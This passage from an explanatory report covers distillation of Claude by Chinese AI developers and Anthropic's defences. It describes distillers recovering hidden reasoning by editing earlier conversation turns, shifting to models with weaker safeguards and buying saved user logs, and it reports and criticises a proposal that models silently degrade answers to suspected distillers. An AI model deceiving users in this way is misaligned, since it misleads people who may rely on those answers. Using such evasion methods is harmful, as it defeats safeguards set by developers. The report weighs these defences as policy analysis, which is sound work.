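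A later experiment had much better results. In *s1*, published in early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions, each paired with a Google model's step-by-step reasoning and answer. The Alibaba model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 27 per cent to 50 per cent. That is a gain of seven problems out of 30, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

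Differences in what the student models had learned beforehand may explain why the two results differ. Alibaba's model had already learned a great deal of mathematics and needed to learn how to work through long problems. The 2023 models lacked the underlying knowledge, and training them to copy answers did not supply it. Distillation probably transfers problem-solving methods much more easily than broad knowledge. The campaigns fit this pattern, since they concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use.

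The experiments also show that the number of exchanges can overstate or understate how much a campaign gained. In *s1*, 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to make a difference, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered despite being far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million. Many millions of repetitive exchanges might add little.

Anthropic argues that the gains are large and extend across many tasks. In its own research, a student model improved significantly after training on fewer exchanges than these companies collected, and it could also help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks that the exchanges hardly mentioned. Anthropic did not publish figures with this claim, and it has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. The most convincing test would be to train the same large model with and without the collected answers, but only the Chinese developers have the material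 to do that for their own models.

### What a student lacks

Someone who steals the weights gets a finished model and, as Toner explained, doesn't need the expert team or the months of research that went into it. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but a distiller still needs a capable student model to start with, staff who know how to use the answers, and many chips.

Chips remain a serious constraint. In November the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that had Claude's answers would still need chips to train its own model, which it would not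 need if it had stolen the weights.

A distiller can also copy only a model that it can query. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it did not offer to the general public. A thief with access to the company's storage, however, could take a model that nobody outside had ever used. A distilled copy also falls behind whenever the original improves, so rivals have to collect new answers, as MiniMax did within a day of Anthropic's release. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a model on answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

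A student does resemble a stolen model in two ways, though. Its developer can run it without the original company's filters and monitoring, and Anthropic found that Claude's safeguards did not carry over to a distilled student. The original company also can't take the student back by closing an account, and several Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

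Anthropic's first defence is to check who its customers are. It has tightened checks on accounts for schools, start-ups and security researchers, which fraudsters often imitated, and it can require users it suspects to prove their identity. These checks inconvenience real students and small companies, and they work poorly against a reseller with stolen identities. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

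Limits on requests per account have a similar weakness. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A programmer running several AI agents could plausibly make as many. A limit low enough to stop Alibaba would also stop some of Anthropic's best customers, and a distiller could get around it by opening more accounts.

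Detection works better when it looks at many accounts together, because a request for help with data analysis that looks ordinary on its own stands out when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of near-identical ones. Anthropic has built software to recognise such patterns. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article, reports the company's claim that the software wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of cases. At that rate, checking a million honest accounts could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.

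The consequences of a false accusation depend on what the company does next. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general sale, it passed requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model and told the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. An honest customer could then complain or go elsewhere. In their September advisory, the three US agencies suggested the harsher step of subtly altering answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This could be dangerous if the customer was relying on the answers for software or medical research. Secrecy makes it harder for a distiller to notice and adapt, but that benefit doesn't seem to justify deceiving users when the company can't be sure which of them are distillers.

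Companies can also hide the teacher's reasoning. Models such as Claude work through a problem before they answer, and *s1* suggests that these steps are valuable to a student. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary and keeps the full reasoning encrypted. Some distillers found ways to recover the full reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation, so in August Anthropic began to block such changes for new API accounts. It later extended the block to every API account using its newest models.

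Some honest developers also edit earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that their programs may now receive an error unless the developers rewrite the programs or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning. Continuing without that reasoning can make answers significantly longer and so more expensive. Because the reasoning is hidden, customers also can't read the full steps to find out why an answer went wrong.

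According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that its measures had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. It admitted that the measures had also reduced its revenue, taken up engineering time and might disrupt legitimate users. The figure measures what distillers can collect, not how much worse their models become. They can still train on the final answers.

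Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Z.AI gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after Anthropic's safeguards interfered. It turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its employees thought those models' safeguards were weaker. Companies could respond by sharing the signs of a campaign. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

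The defences may be slowing at least one developer. According to a single unnamed source cited by The Business Times, Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. The model's size, about 3 trillion weights, may also have contributed to the delay. That same month, Z.AI released a smaller model that it said matched others with 2 to 3 trillion weights.

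Answers first given to honest customers may be the hardest supply to cut off. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that saved their users' exchanges. The requests came from real people doing ordinary work, so they would not show the repetition that Anthropic's software looks for. Anthropic can cut off an intermediary it catches selling conversations, but it can't recover the ones already sold.
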